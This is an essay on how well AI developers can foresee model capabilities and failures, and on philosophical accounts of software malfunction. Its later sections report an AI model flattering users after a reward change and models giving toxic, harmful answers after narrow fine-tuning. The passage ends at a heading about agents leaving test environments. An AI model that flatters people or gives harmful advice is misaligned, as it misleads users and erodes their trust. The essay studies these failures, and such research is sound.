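OpenAI's GPT-3 shows how a general expectation can be right while the details remain unknown. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied its *in-context learning*, in which a user puts a few solved examples in the prompt and the model applies the pattern to a new case. For instance, the user might give three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word. The model's weights do not change during this process.

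OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2 had shown some of this ability, but it did much worse than systems trained for each task separately. The developers knew that larger models predicted text better, and thought it plausible that larger models would also learn better from examples. They trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, to test that hypothesis.

The hypothesis was correct, but progress was uneven. With examples in the prompt, a version with 13 billion weights added two-digit numbers correctly about half the time. The full model got all the two-digit additions right, about 80% of the three-digit ones and a quarter of the four-digit ones. The team searched the training data for the three-digit addition problems used in the test and found fewer than 1% of them, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

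The developers had therefore intended and broadly predicted in-context learning, and they found the arithmetic by testing before release.

GPT-3's developers were less successful at explaining what it could not do. It did no better than chance on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The developers suspected that the architecture was partly responsible, because GPT-3 processes text in one direction only and the task requires comparing two passages. Two years later Google's PaLM, a larger model that also processes text in one direction, scored above chance. The developers knew the architecture in detail and their explanation was reasonable, but scale turned out to be enough to overcome the apparent limit.

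### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

The training objective L itself is much easier to predict than arithmetic or word meanings. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when data and computing power are not the bottleneck, the loss depends on the number of weights N roughly as follows:

L(N) ≈ (N<sub>c</sub> / N)<sup>0.076</sup>

N<sub>c</sub> is a constant that researchers estimate from experiments. Making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10<sup>−0.076</sup>, or about 0.84, which is a reduction of about 16%. A company can therefore train several small models, draw a line through their results, and estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it.

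But no one can tell from a 16% fall in loss whether the model will be able to add. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the full model got 80%. They argued that predictable falls in loss encourage companies to invest in larger models, while unpredictable abilities make the consequences hard to foresee. They also noted that people can type almost anything into a language model, so developers cannot try every input before release.

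In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many similar cases from several families of models. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and noted that simple extrapolation from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Scores for a typical emergent ability stay near chance as models grow, then rise steeply. If this pattern is common, developers cannot learn what a large model will do by testing small ones, and may discover an ability only after training a model that has it.

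Wei and colleagues noted, however, that on some tasks where small models scored no better than chance, the probability these models gave to correct answers was already rising with model size. The scores did not show this improvement because they counted only whether the final answer was right.

### The arithmetic of a whole answer

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made that point a general objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many sudden jumps in performance come from the researcher's choice of score, not from a sudden change in the model.

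Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors at different positions are independent. The probability that the whole answer is right is p multiplied by itself 20 times:

P(all 20 right) = p<sup>20</sup>

| Each token right (p) | Whole answer right (p<sup>20</sup>) |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | about 1% |
| 0.90 | about 12% |
| 0.95 | about 36% |
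| 0.99 | about 82% |

Raising p from 0.80 to 0.81 adds only about a third of a percentage point to the final score, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about 15 points. A model can therefore improve steadily for a long time while its score barely changes. The size of the test also matters. At p = 0.70, a model would get fewer than one answer in a thousand completely right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test with a hundred questions.

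When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden rise in arithmetic performance became gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option highest. By choosing a strict enough scoring method, they produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks as well.

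This is a good objection to the claim that abilities appear from nowhere, but some jumps still matter in practice. For a user who needs the whole answer to be right, a rise from 1% to 82% is a real change in what the system can do, even if p rose smoothly. A hospital, for example, has little use for a prescription with only 16 of its 20 tokens right. The objection matters more to developers, because it gives them a reason to measure p in small models instead of waiting for the whole answer to come out right.

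The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and often they aren't. If a model instead got either every token in an answer right or every token wrong, then with p at 0.80 it would get 80% of whole answers right, not 1%. Real tasks usually fall between these extremes, so a developer has to find out how errors cluster before the formula can give a useful forecast.

There is also evidence that some jumps in performance remain under gradual measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that, even on these measures, performance on certain tasks stayed near chance until the pre-training loss fell below a threshold. Gradual measures make forecasting easier on many tasks, but developers cannot assume in advance that a new task is one of them.

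### How far developers can forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains some of the best evidence that developers can predict what a model will do. Shortly after training began, the team predicted the finished model's loss on a body of OpenAI's own computer code, using only models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. They fitted this curve, where C is computing power:

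L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c

The constants a and b describe how the loss falls (b is negative), and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much computing power the developers used. The prediction was accurate.

The team also predicted a practical ability, how often GPT-4 would solve problems from a programming test called HumanEval, using smaller models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. They worked with the logarithm of the success rate. This helps because, for the 20-token answer, log(p<sup>20</sup>) = 20 log p, so a steep rise in the success rate for whole answers becomes a gradual improvement in each token.

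These predictions were mostly good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. The team also left out the 15 hardest problems. Small models rarely solve hard problems, so they provide little data for estimating a trend, but a new ability would be most noticeable on those problems.

In a test called "hindsight neglect", a model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, so simple extrapolation suggested that GPT-4 would do worse still. Instead, GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

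By 2025 researchers were also forecasting capabilities using models from many companies. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation group METR, introduced the *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The researchers found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. The rate greatly affects forecasts, since doubling every seven months makes the horizon about 11 times longer in two years, compared with 64 times if it doubles every four months. The measure is based mainly on software tasks and averages over them, so it can't show which particular tasks the next model will complete.

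*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, predicted scores on specific tests by estimating a model's general ability from its release date or the computing power used to train it, and then estimating its score from that ability. They predicted that by the start of 2026 the best systems would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repair problems. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast was somewhat too high but close enough to be useful to a company planning its next release.

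In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how to predict what an existing model will do once millions of people use it. If a behaviour occurs once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of showing it, but a popular service may produce it every day. Rather than wait for the behaviour to appear, the researchers estimated how likely each test request was to produce it, then used the pattern among the highest probabilities to estimate the risk for a much larger number of requests. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. This can help developers notice a rare behaviour before release if they have thought to look for it and the test requests resemble what users will ask.

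All these methods forecast performance on something that researchers have already decided to measure. They give developers real foresight, but an outside group can use most of them just as effectively as the company that trained the model.

### Anthropic's Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, has computer-security abilities that were unintended in one respect but not entirely unexpected. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. They wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and attributed the abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

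The explanation is plausible because repairing a security flaw and exploiting it both require understanding how the program fails. Anthropic had wanted a model that was better at programming, and a better programmer is likely to be better at breaking programs. But a capability can be foreseen even if it was "not explicitly trained". Anthropic regularly tested its models' security skills, so it knew they might improve.

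The size of the improvement was harder to anticipate. A month earlier, the company had written that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In its internal tests, the model's success rate at developing exploits by itself was generally near zero. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the team reran the experiment.

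Carlini and colleagues found a similar change in tests on about a thousand open-source projects. They graded each crash on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs. The team then turned to unknown flaws, partly because the model could not have memorised unpublished answers. Testing on unknown flaws avoids the problem in Harding and Sharadin's example of Kevin, who may have seen the same vases before.

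Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, gives a fuller account of when the company learned about the model's abilities. Early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities. Anthropic was concerned enough that, for the first time, it arranged a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely. After internal use began on 24 February, testing revealed what Anthropic called a "striking leap" in security skills, so the company gave the model only to selected partners. Anthropic also reported that the model's overall gains were above the trend of its earlier models.

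Anthropic therefore had a general warning during training, learned about the specific abilities through testing, and acted on them before any public release. Outside measurements suggest that others could also see that models were improving in this area. The British government's AI Security Institute, which has tracked cybersecurity skills in AI models since 2023, described Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' security tasks.

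In May, Anthropic's researchers were still describing an abrupt change, a "step-change" over earlier models (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). They had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack. The p<sup>20</sup> calculation suggests one way such a jump might occur even if the underlying skills improved gradually, since an attack with many steps fails if any step fails. Confirming this explanation would require measuring the steps separately.

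Anthropic had not specifically trained the model for cybersecurity, but within weeks it gave partners the model on terms that allowed them to use it only for that purpose. According to the ICE theory, the model thereby acquired a function in defensive security, but only because Anthropic had already found that it could do the work.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI planned for a dangerous level of cybersecurity ability well before one of its models reached it. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

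On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached this level. The company had run the relevant tests over the previous few days and concluded only the night before that it could not rule this out. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but the developers were concerned that its training data might have included some of the material. They built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said the company had delayed parts of its development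 and release to strengthen its safeguards.

OpenAI had foreseen this kind of ability and written down how it would respond, but it did not know from Astra's design that the model would have it. The framework was useful because it set out what the company should test for. An outside body could also write such a framework, but it would need access to an unreleased model to apply it.

### Old ciphers

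The use of AI to solve historical ciphers in the autumn of 2026 is closer to a capability discovered after release. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. According to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), users of general AI models solved most of the ciphers on his list in the month or so after mid-September. Some used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing on 3 September, and others used Anthropic's models.

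Carter Church, an AI engineer, used Astra to decode a letter from 1809 that Napoleon had ordered his stepson to send to one of his generals. The letter was about two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reported that Church gave the model one prompt and one image, and that it finished six hours later. Church then spent some evenings reviewing the result and asked Tomokiyo to verify it. He told AFP that he had needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period.

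Church argued that the solution was easy to check because a wrong key would almost never turn the whole letter into coherent text that also fitted the history. This test is strong for a long message but weaker for a short one, because a solver who can adjust the rules enough may be able to extract a readable sentence from almost anything. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, reported that an Anthropic model appeared to have solved a famous 370-year-old puzzle of only 64 numbers. Because the puzzle is so short, that claim needs more checking than Church's.

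A model may need little direction to break an encrypted message. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quoted an account from Crypto Cellar Research, a website that publishes unbroken messages from the Enigma cipher machine. A user had only asked Astra to see whether it could break any of them. The model picked a promising German message from the Second World War and guessed that it contained a place name repeated twice. It then wrote software to search for machine settings consistent with the guess, and found the correct key. The historian behind the website later reported in a comment that someone had broken another message on 20 September with the help of Claude Opus 5.

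Developers could have seen earlier signs that their models might be able to do this. In July, *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) publicised CryptanalysisBench, a test with 191 code-breaking tasks. Five leading models each broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes that already had a known practical attack. The tasks came mainly from modern computer cryptography, so they did not show that a model could read an old handwritten letter, but the results gave anyone who saw them reason to try.

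On his blog, Cryptiana (2026), Tomokiyo wrote in February or early March that AI failed at a simple puzzle in which small raised numbers stood for letters of the alphabet. Within eight months he told AFP that he had "mixed feelings" about how easily AI had solved such difficult problems. His earlier remark was a fair report of one failure, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting what the next models could do, or perhaps even what the same model could do with a better prompt.

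OpenAI's public statements do not show whether anyone there knew before September that Astra could read Napoleonic letters. OpenAI probably expected the model to be good at code-breaking in general, given its other results. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised its strength in broad areas such as software engineering, cybersecurity and science. This does not establish which specific abilities OpenAI had tested, because a company may test more than it advertises or advertise a broad area without testing everything in it. The public learned from users that Astra could read the letters.

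Those users had no access to Astra's weights or training records. They had the finished model and Tomokiyo's list of difficult problems, whose solutions could not have been in the training data because nobody had found them. Church's letter was in an online academic archive, where OpenAI's staff could also have found it. But a developer would have to search many archives to find every problem that its model might solve.

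## Unanticipated failures and the idea of malfunction

Developers can fail to foresee what their systems get wrong as well as what they get right, but failures also raise the question of whether the system malfunctioned. Suppose the hospital's system leaves a medicine out of a discharge summary. Everyone may agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the system broke, was badly designed, or worked as designed while the hospital expected too much of it. Calling the omission a *malfunction* implies that the system fell short of a standard. If training produces systems that have no such standard, nobody, including the developer, can know that one of them has malfunctioned.

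### Failing at a job and causing harm while doing it

The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker holds that functions and malfunctions come together, because anything with an intended function can fail to perform it. In slightly simplified form, Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, counts a failure as a malfunction if it meets two conditions:

- The artifact fails to perform its intended function, and performing that function is physically possible.
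- The failure happens when a competent operator tries to use the artifact for that function, in conditions its makers designed it for.

The first condition excludes perpetual motion machines and magic amulets. Baker accepts that these have functions they never perform, but she doesn't call that malfunctioning. The second condition excludes a car that has run out of fuel and a computer in the hands of a two-year-old.

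The missing medicine seems to meet both conditions, but a wrong diagnosis does not, because the developer never intended the system to diagnose. The second condition is harder to apply to a language model than to a car. Engineers know which fuels and temperatures a car needs, whereas a model's developer can't list every kind of note it will handle well. And because results depend on how the prompt is worded, a developer could blame almost any failure on the operator. Judging fairly would require an independent standard for competent prompting, such as whether the operator followed the developer's instructions.

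Baker names several sources of malfunction, including overly soft metal in a key, too much sand in mortar, and the launch damage that destroyed the space shuttle Columbia. She also includes defective designs, such as the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which exploded on impact. Other philosophers would put design defects in a separate category, and the difference matters a great deal for software.

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) divides malfunction into two kinds. An artifact *dysfunctions* when it is less reliable or effective at its job than we can justifiably expect of things of its type. A starter motor with missing teeth sometimes fails to start the car, and a cracked windscreen wiper leaves streaks. An artifact *misfunctions* when it does its job but also has unwanted effects. The paper's example is a film camera that took good pictures but could overheat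 and burn the person using it.

Floridi and colleagues treat safety as a constraint on how a camera performs its function, rather than as part of the function. If the function were to take pictures *safely*, overheating would be another way of failing at it. But they argue that there is no end to the harms a camera ought to avoid, and a function that listed them all would be useless.

A product can have unwanted effects without misfunctioning. A petrol car, for example, pollutes even when it is in perfect order. Floridi and colleagues assess such effects by whether a comparable product could do the same job without them, and they expected people to judge polluting cars differently once clean ones were widely available at a similar cost. The same could happen with AI. If every summarising system sometimes invents a detail, a hospital may accept this as a drawback of using one, but it has grounds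 for complaint once a comparable system stops doing it. A developer's claim that the effect is unavoidable could therefore become false because a competitor built a system without it.

### Why software might never break down

Floridi and colleagues argue that software, unlike a starter motor, cannot dysfunction. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. A copy of a program dysfunctions only if it is less reliable or effective than we can expect of copies of that program.
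2. All the copies contain the same instructions, so on working hardware they do the same thing.
3. So no copy is worse than the others because of its software.
4. If every copy fails to do what the designers wanted, the fault is in the design.
5. So what people call software malfunctions are really hardware failures or design errors.

Suppose a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes an instruction that adds them. Every copy of the program will add. Floridi and colleagues conclude that the program works correctly as an adding program, and that the error is the programmer's.

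The argument relies on a *specification*, a statement of required behaviour, to locate the fault. In one of its examples, a program is required to find the factorial of a whole number (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24). An engineer defines a function that satisfies the specification, chooses a step-by-step method for calculating it, writes the code and runs it on a machine. If the method adds where it should multiply, the designer made a mistake. If the method and the code are right but a memory chip fails, the hardware is at fault. Once investigators have checked every level, there is no remaining fault to attribute to the software itself.

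Engineers can use a specification to identify malfunctions because they treat it as a rule for the program to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains that a scientist whose experiment contradicts a hypothesis revises the hypothesis, but an engineer whose test contradicts a specification revises the program. In Anscombe's terms, the specification is like a shopping list, which tells a shopper what to buy, rather than a detective's notes, which record what the shopper bought. The specification can still be flawed, and the entry points out that checking it against what clients really wanted would require access to their mental states.

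Floridi and colleagues allow that a whole type of software can misfunction, in a loose sense. They imagine a word processor that restarts whenever someone types in a left-to-right language, switches to a right-to-left one and indents the text. The effect is avoidable if a comparable word processor does not do this, but they still trace it to poor design. They also trace a real case from 2008 to poor design. An update to the online game *EVE Online* used the name of a file that the operating system needed to start, and several thousand computers would not start.

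In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2020) agrees that apparent miscomputations are all either hardware problems or programming errors. This is close to Samuel's view that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, and it makes engineers responsible for nearly everything their programs do.

In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, De Haas and Houkes (2025) reject two assumptions behind the argument that software cannot malfunction. The first is *complete control*, the idea that an engineer fully determines a machine's behaviour by writing the program. They reply that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault. The second is *self-containedness*, the idea that a program is a single unit. They argue that a program in practice depends on many other people's programs and actions, so its performance can vary without any hardware failure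 or design error.

Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), one of whom co-authored the original argument, are not fully convinced. Their paper extending the debate to machine learning, *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, objects that de Haas and Houkes explain the *EVE Online* case by moving the blame from the game's engineers to the Windows engineers, who let the update delete the file. This is a fair objection to that example, but it does not show that developers have complete control. If two companies' programs each meet their own specification and fail only in combination, it may be impossible to say which company made the design error.

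The argument of Floridi and colleagues fits a trained model surprisingly well, except for the word "design" in step 4. Every copy of the model has the same weights. Many services choose each token partly at random, so one copy may write a good summary and then a bad one from the same notes, but every copy has the same chance of doing so. The design error in the multiplication program was a plus sign that somebody typed instead of a multiplication sign. Nobody typed an instruction to leave out medicines, so the model has no such line to correct. Calling the omission a design error may mean only that different training would have produced a better model, which is true of every model.

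### A model with no specification of its own

Buda and colleagues think that trained models lack something more basic, a functional specification of their own. In ordinary software, the specification comes first and the program has to satisfy it, whereas what a machine learning model does comes out of its training, so any specification of it is a product of that process.

They recommend looking at an *ML system* with three components instead of judging the model in isolation. The *training sample* is the data, the *training engine* is the program that adjusts the weights, and the *learned model* is the result of running that engine on that sample. The training engine is conventional software and does have a specification, which for a language model includes making the loss L small. Getting the formula for L wrong is a familiar kind of programming mistake. But the training engine can work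 perfectly and still produce a model that summarises badly.

Buda and colleagues sort errors according to where they arise. The hospital examples here are hypothetical.

| Type of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The data or the training settings are inconsistent or incomplete | The developer leaves out all notes from the psychiatric wards |
| Prediction | The output differs from the true answer | A summary gives the wrong dose |
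| Justification | The output is right for a bad reason | The system names the right medicine because it always copies the last one mentioned |

One example of a justification error is a program that learned to tell wolves from dogs. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and researchers found that the program was judging by the background. It could score well as long as wolves kept appearing in snow, so anyone who looked only at its scores would miss the error, even if they had built the program.

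Prediction errors, by contrast, will occur however carefully the developer works. Buda and colleagues write the relation between an input X and the correct answer Y as:

Y = F(X) + ε

F is the pattern that connects inputs with answers, and ε stands for everything that affects the answer but does not appear in the input. Training produces only an approximation of F. Even a model that had learned F exactly would make mistakes because of ε. For example, if two patients had identical notes but different diseases, no system could diagnose both correctly from the notes alone.

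The paper also cites a theorem that all classification programs perform equally well on new inputs when we average over every possible dataset. The theorem is less relevant to a hospital, whose notes are not a random selection from every possible dataset. One program can be much better than another at classifying the notes the hospital receives.

If some wrong answers are inevitable, a wrong answer doesn't by itself show that the system has malfunctioned. We can check a dose against the facts about the patient, but those facts don't determine how many wrong doses a working system may produce. Somebody has to set that limit, for instance by writing into the contract that no more than one summary in fifty may omit a medicine. We can't base the limit on what the trained model does, because the model would then always meet it.

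Angius and Plebe (2023), in *From Coding To Curing*, reach a similar conclusion from the way developers work. They describe a shift from *coding*, or writing programs, to *curing*, or selecting and preparing the data that a model learns from. Using self-driving vehicles as their case, they argue that what a trained model does depends much more on this preparation than on its algorithms. They also argue that such models do not implement specifications in any of the usual senses based on intentions, and that we should therefore assess whether experiments support a model's use rather than whether it is correct.

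Training data are an incomplete specification, even though developers choose them for a purpose. A thousand good discharge summaries show something about what a summary should be. But examples leave open what to do in cases they don't cover, as researchers found when they moved the CoinRun agent's coin. A written rule such as "list every current medicine", by contrast, applies to a new ward immediately. If training gives a model selected functions, they are often as ambiguous as the examples.

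### When misuse becomes proper use

A specification can also change in response to what users do. In 2000 a Japanese retiree, Tatsuo Horiuchi, wanted to paint on his computer without buying expensive graphics software. He didn't like the drawing program that came with the computer, so he used Excel, a spreadsheet program. He drew shapes with its line tool and filled them with colour. According to Buda and colleagues, this would have to count as a malfunction on a strict account of specifications, because Excel's specification did not include making paintings.

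They think this verdict is wrong and adapt Vermaas and Houkes's theory of use plans to explain why. Horiuchi's use was *idiosyncratic* at first and became *innovative* as more people took it up. Experts then developed new techniques for it. Excel's developers eventually made this unforeseen use part of the product by promoting it and releasing better drawing tools.

The same year, Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila, wrote a virus using another feature of Microsoft's software, small programs called macros. The virus stole passwords and spread by email under the subject line "ILOVEYOU". Other people copied and improved it too. This time the developers blocked downloaded macros by default. They had adopted the earlier use, although neither use was in the original specification.

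Buda and colleagues therefore say that a system *miscomputes*, in a practical sense, when it allows a use that its specification explicitly forbids. Unforeseen uses don't count as errors until someone rules them out. The developer of the hospital's system has said that it is not for diagnosis, so, oddly, it would miscompute every time it answered a diagnostic question, even if the answer was right and saved a patient's life.

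The result makes more sense if we separate the system's answer from its permission to give it. If the developer's rule were that the system must *refuse* diagnostic questions, answering one would break the rule. But a warning addressed to doctors doesn't specify how the software should behave, so a doctor who ignores it and gets a correct suggestion has broken a rule without the system malfunctioning. If the developer later tests the system on diagnosis and adds that use to the instructions, the same output will count as proper performance.

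### Prompts, model specifications and constitutions

The strongest reply to Buda and colleagues is that developers now write down what their models should do. A company that builds a product on a model usually gives the model a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the user's messages. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its Claude models. If a model violates one of these documents, the developer normally tries to change the model, just as engineers try to fix a product that doesn't meet its specification.

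The reply succeeds in part. Buda and colleagues are right that nobody derives a model's weights from such a document line by line, as a programmer derives code from a specification. But we can judge a thing by a standard that didn't guide every step in making it. A restaurant can hold a wine to the description on its label, even though no winemaker could have worked out the taste from that description. A published standard gives us something to check a model against, and without it, judgments of malfunction would often depend on what the developer later said it had wanted.

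These documents still fall short of a factorial program's specification. Nobody can prove that a model will follow them, because no checkable chain of steps leads from the document to the weights. They use words such as "helpful" and "harmful" that reasonable people apply differently. They also deal mostly with conduct. A document may prohibit a model from deceiving users without specifying how often it should count the objects in a photograph correctly.

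Different people's instructions can also conflict. Buda and colleagues call it an *implementation miscomputation* when a system departs from its designers' intentions or from the facts, and an *instruction miscomputation* when it departs from what the user asked for. Between August 2024 and May 2025, they tested a Microsoft image generator. When they asked for a person holding a spoon or a fork, it produced realistic pictures of varied people. When they asked for a person holding a knife, it produced cartoon-like male characters with no knife, including a cheerful tomato. When they added "in the kitchen" to the request, it produced realistic people with knives.

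Buda and colleagues think that automatic measures against violent or biased pictures probably caused the change. They didn't need access to Microsoft's system to see that the picture showed a tomato with a wooden spoon and not a person with a knife. Their explanation is less certain because they had to infer it from the pictures, while Microsoft's engineers could have checked which filters were active.

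A published standard also weakens the developer's special position, because a user who sees the model break a rule can say so with as much authority as the people who wrote it. The developer still has some say over how to interpret an unclear rule, but not over what the model did.

### Bad behaviour after narrow training

*Fine-tuning* is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, often for one task, but it can change the model's behavior far beyond that task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the experiment that drew attention to this, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on answers containing computer code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as the training encouraged, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o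 and the Chinese model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code came with a stated educational purpose.

Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the researchers who discovered the phenomenon found it by accident. Knowing exactly which examples they had trained the model on was therefore not enough for them to predict what it would become.

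Later experiments produced the effect with other training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on narrow sets of medical, financial or sports data. Each model gave eight answers to each of 168 questions outside its training subject. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model.

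Fine-tuning on harmless material can also lead a model to give answers that are graded as misaligned. *Position* (2026), which criticises the evidence behind much research on misalignment, describes one model fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences and another on preferences for toilet humour. A separate model graded their answers for coherence and alignment. It graded 54 of the aesthetic model's 918 coherent answers as misaligned (5.88%), and 47 of the toilet-humour model's 1,039 (4.52%). Other researchers had found a rate of 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. If these low rates are typical, either training on harmless preferences can make a model misaligned or the grading picks up something besides misalignment.

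There are good reasons to doubt the measurements. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on small features of the training data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, mostly because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and realign them repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the measured rate can change substantially depending on which judge or cut-off point is used to score the same answers, and that the usual measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

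*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it was concentrated in very large ones. The models usually learned their narrow task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early prevented the misalignment and kept more than 90% of their performance on the task.

This last finding helps to classify the failure. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to write code and the model starts giving customers vicious advice. It still writes the code, so it hasn't dysfunctioned. But it *misfunctions* by Floridi and colleagues' test, because it has an unwanted effect that comparable available models lack. The cause is a design error in Buda and colleagues' sense, either in the examples or in the length of the training. A low training loss would not change this diagnosis, because the company wanted an assistant for its customers,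 not just a close match to the examples.

A researcher who fine-tunes a model to study misalignment may intend it to give vicious advice, and would be disappointed if it stayed polite. Her model could have the same weights as one that malfunctions by its developer's standards. This supports the view that whether a model malfunctions depends on people's plans and standards, although how often it gives bad answers does not.

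Anyone who could ask the fine-tuned model general questions could have discovered the problem, but a developer who tested only the code it wrote would have missed it. Some evidence suggests that people with deeper access could have predicted it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity in response to a test question, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. But they made that prediction after others had discovered the effect and worked out how to score it, and the same access would have been of little use to someone who didn't know what to look for.

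Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists three sorts of explanation. Fine-tuning may strengthen a harmful persona already latent in the model, the model may respond to the intentions that the examples imply, or the training process itself may produce the effect. The second explanation fits quite well with the finding that educational examples don't produce the effect, but it fits badly with the results for harmless preferences.

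### The update that flattered its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It praised poor ideas and could encourage a user's anger or doubts when it should have questioned them. Users soon complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI then published an explanation of the failure. Among other changes, it had added a reward based on whether users gave the model's answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. The model had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases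 specifically measured flattery. The company went ahead with the release and later said this was the wrong decision.

The updated model's flattery is best described as a malfunction caused by a design error in its rewards. The model did well by the thumbs-up reward, so one could instead call the flattery correct behaviour by a wrong standard. But OpenAI used that reward as a means of producing a good assistant, not as a final statement of what the model was for. Its Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users, and when the reward conflicted with that rule, OpenAI changed the training and kept the rule.

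Every copy of the update behaved the same way, so no single copy was defective. Floridi and colleagues point out that when a whole type of product has a harmful fault, the manufacturer has to recall the type, because repairing individual items would be pointless. OpenAI's withdrawal of the update was much like a recall. The earlier version provided the comparison that Floridi and colleagues require, since it did the same job with less flattery.

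Users were as well placed as OpenAI to recognise the failure, and in practice they did so more effectively. Expert testers had sensed it, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the measured results. OpenAI was much better placed to explain the failure, because outsiders could see the flattery but not the change in the rewards. However, its explanation came from investigating the failure afterwards rather than from having designed the update.

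### Agents that left their test environments

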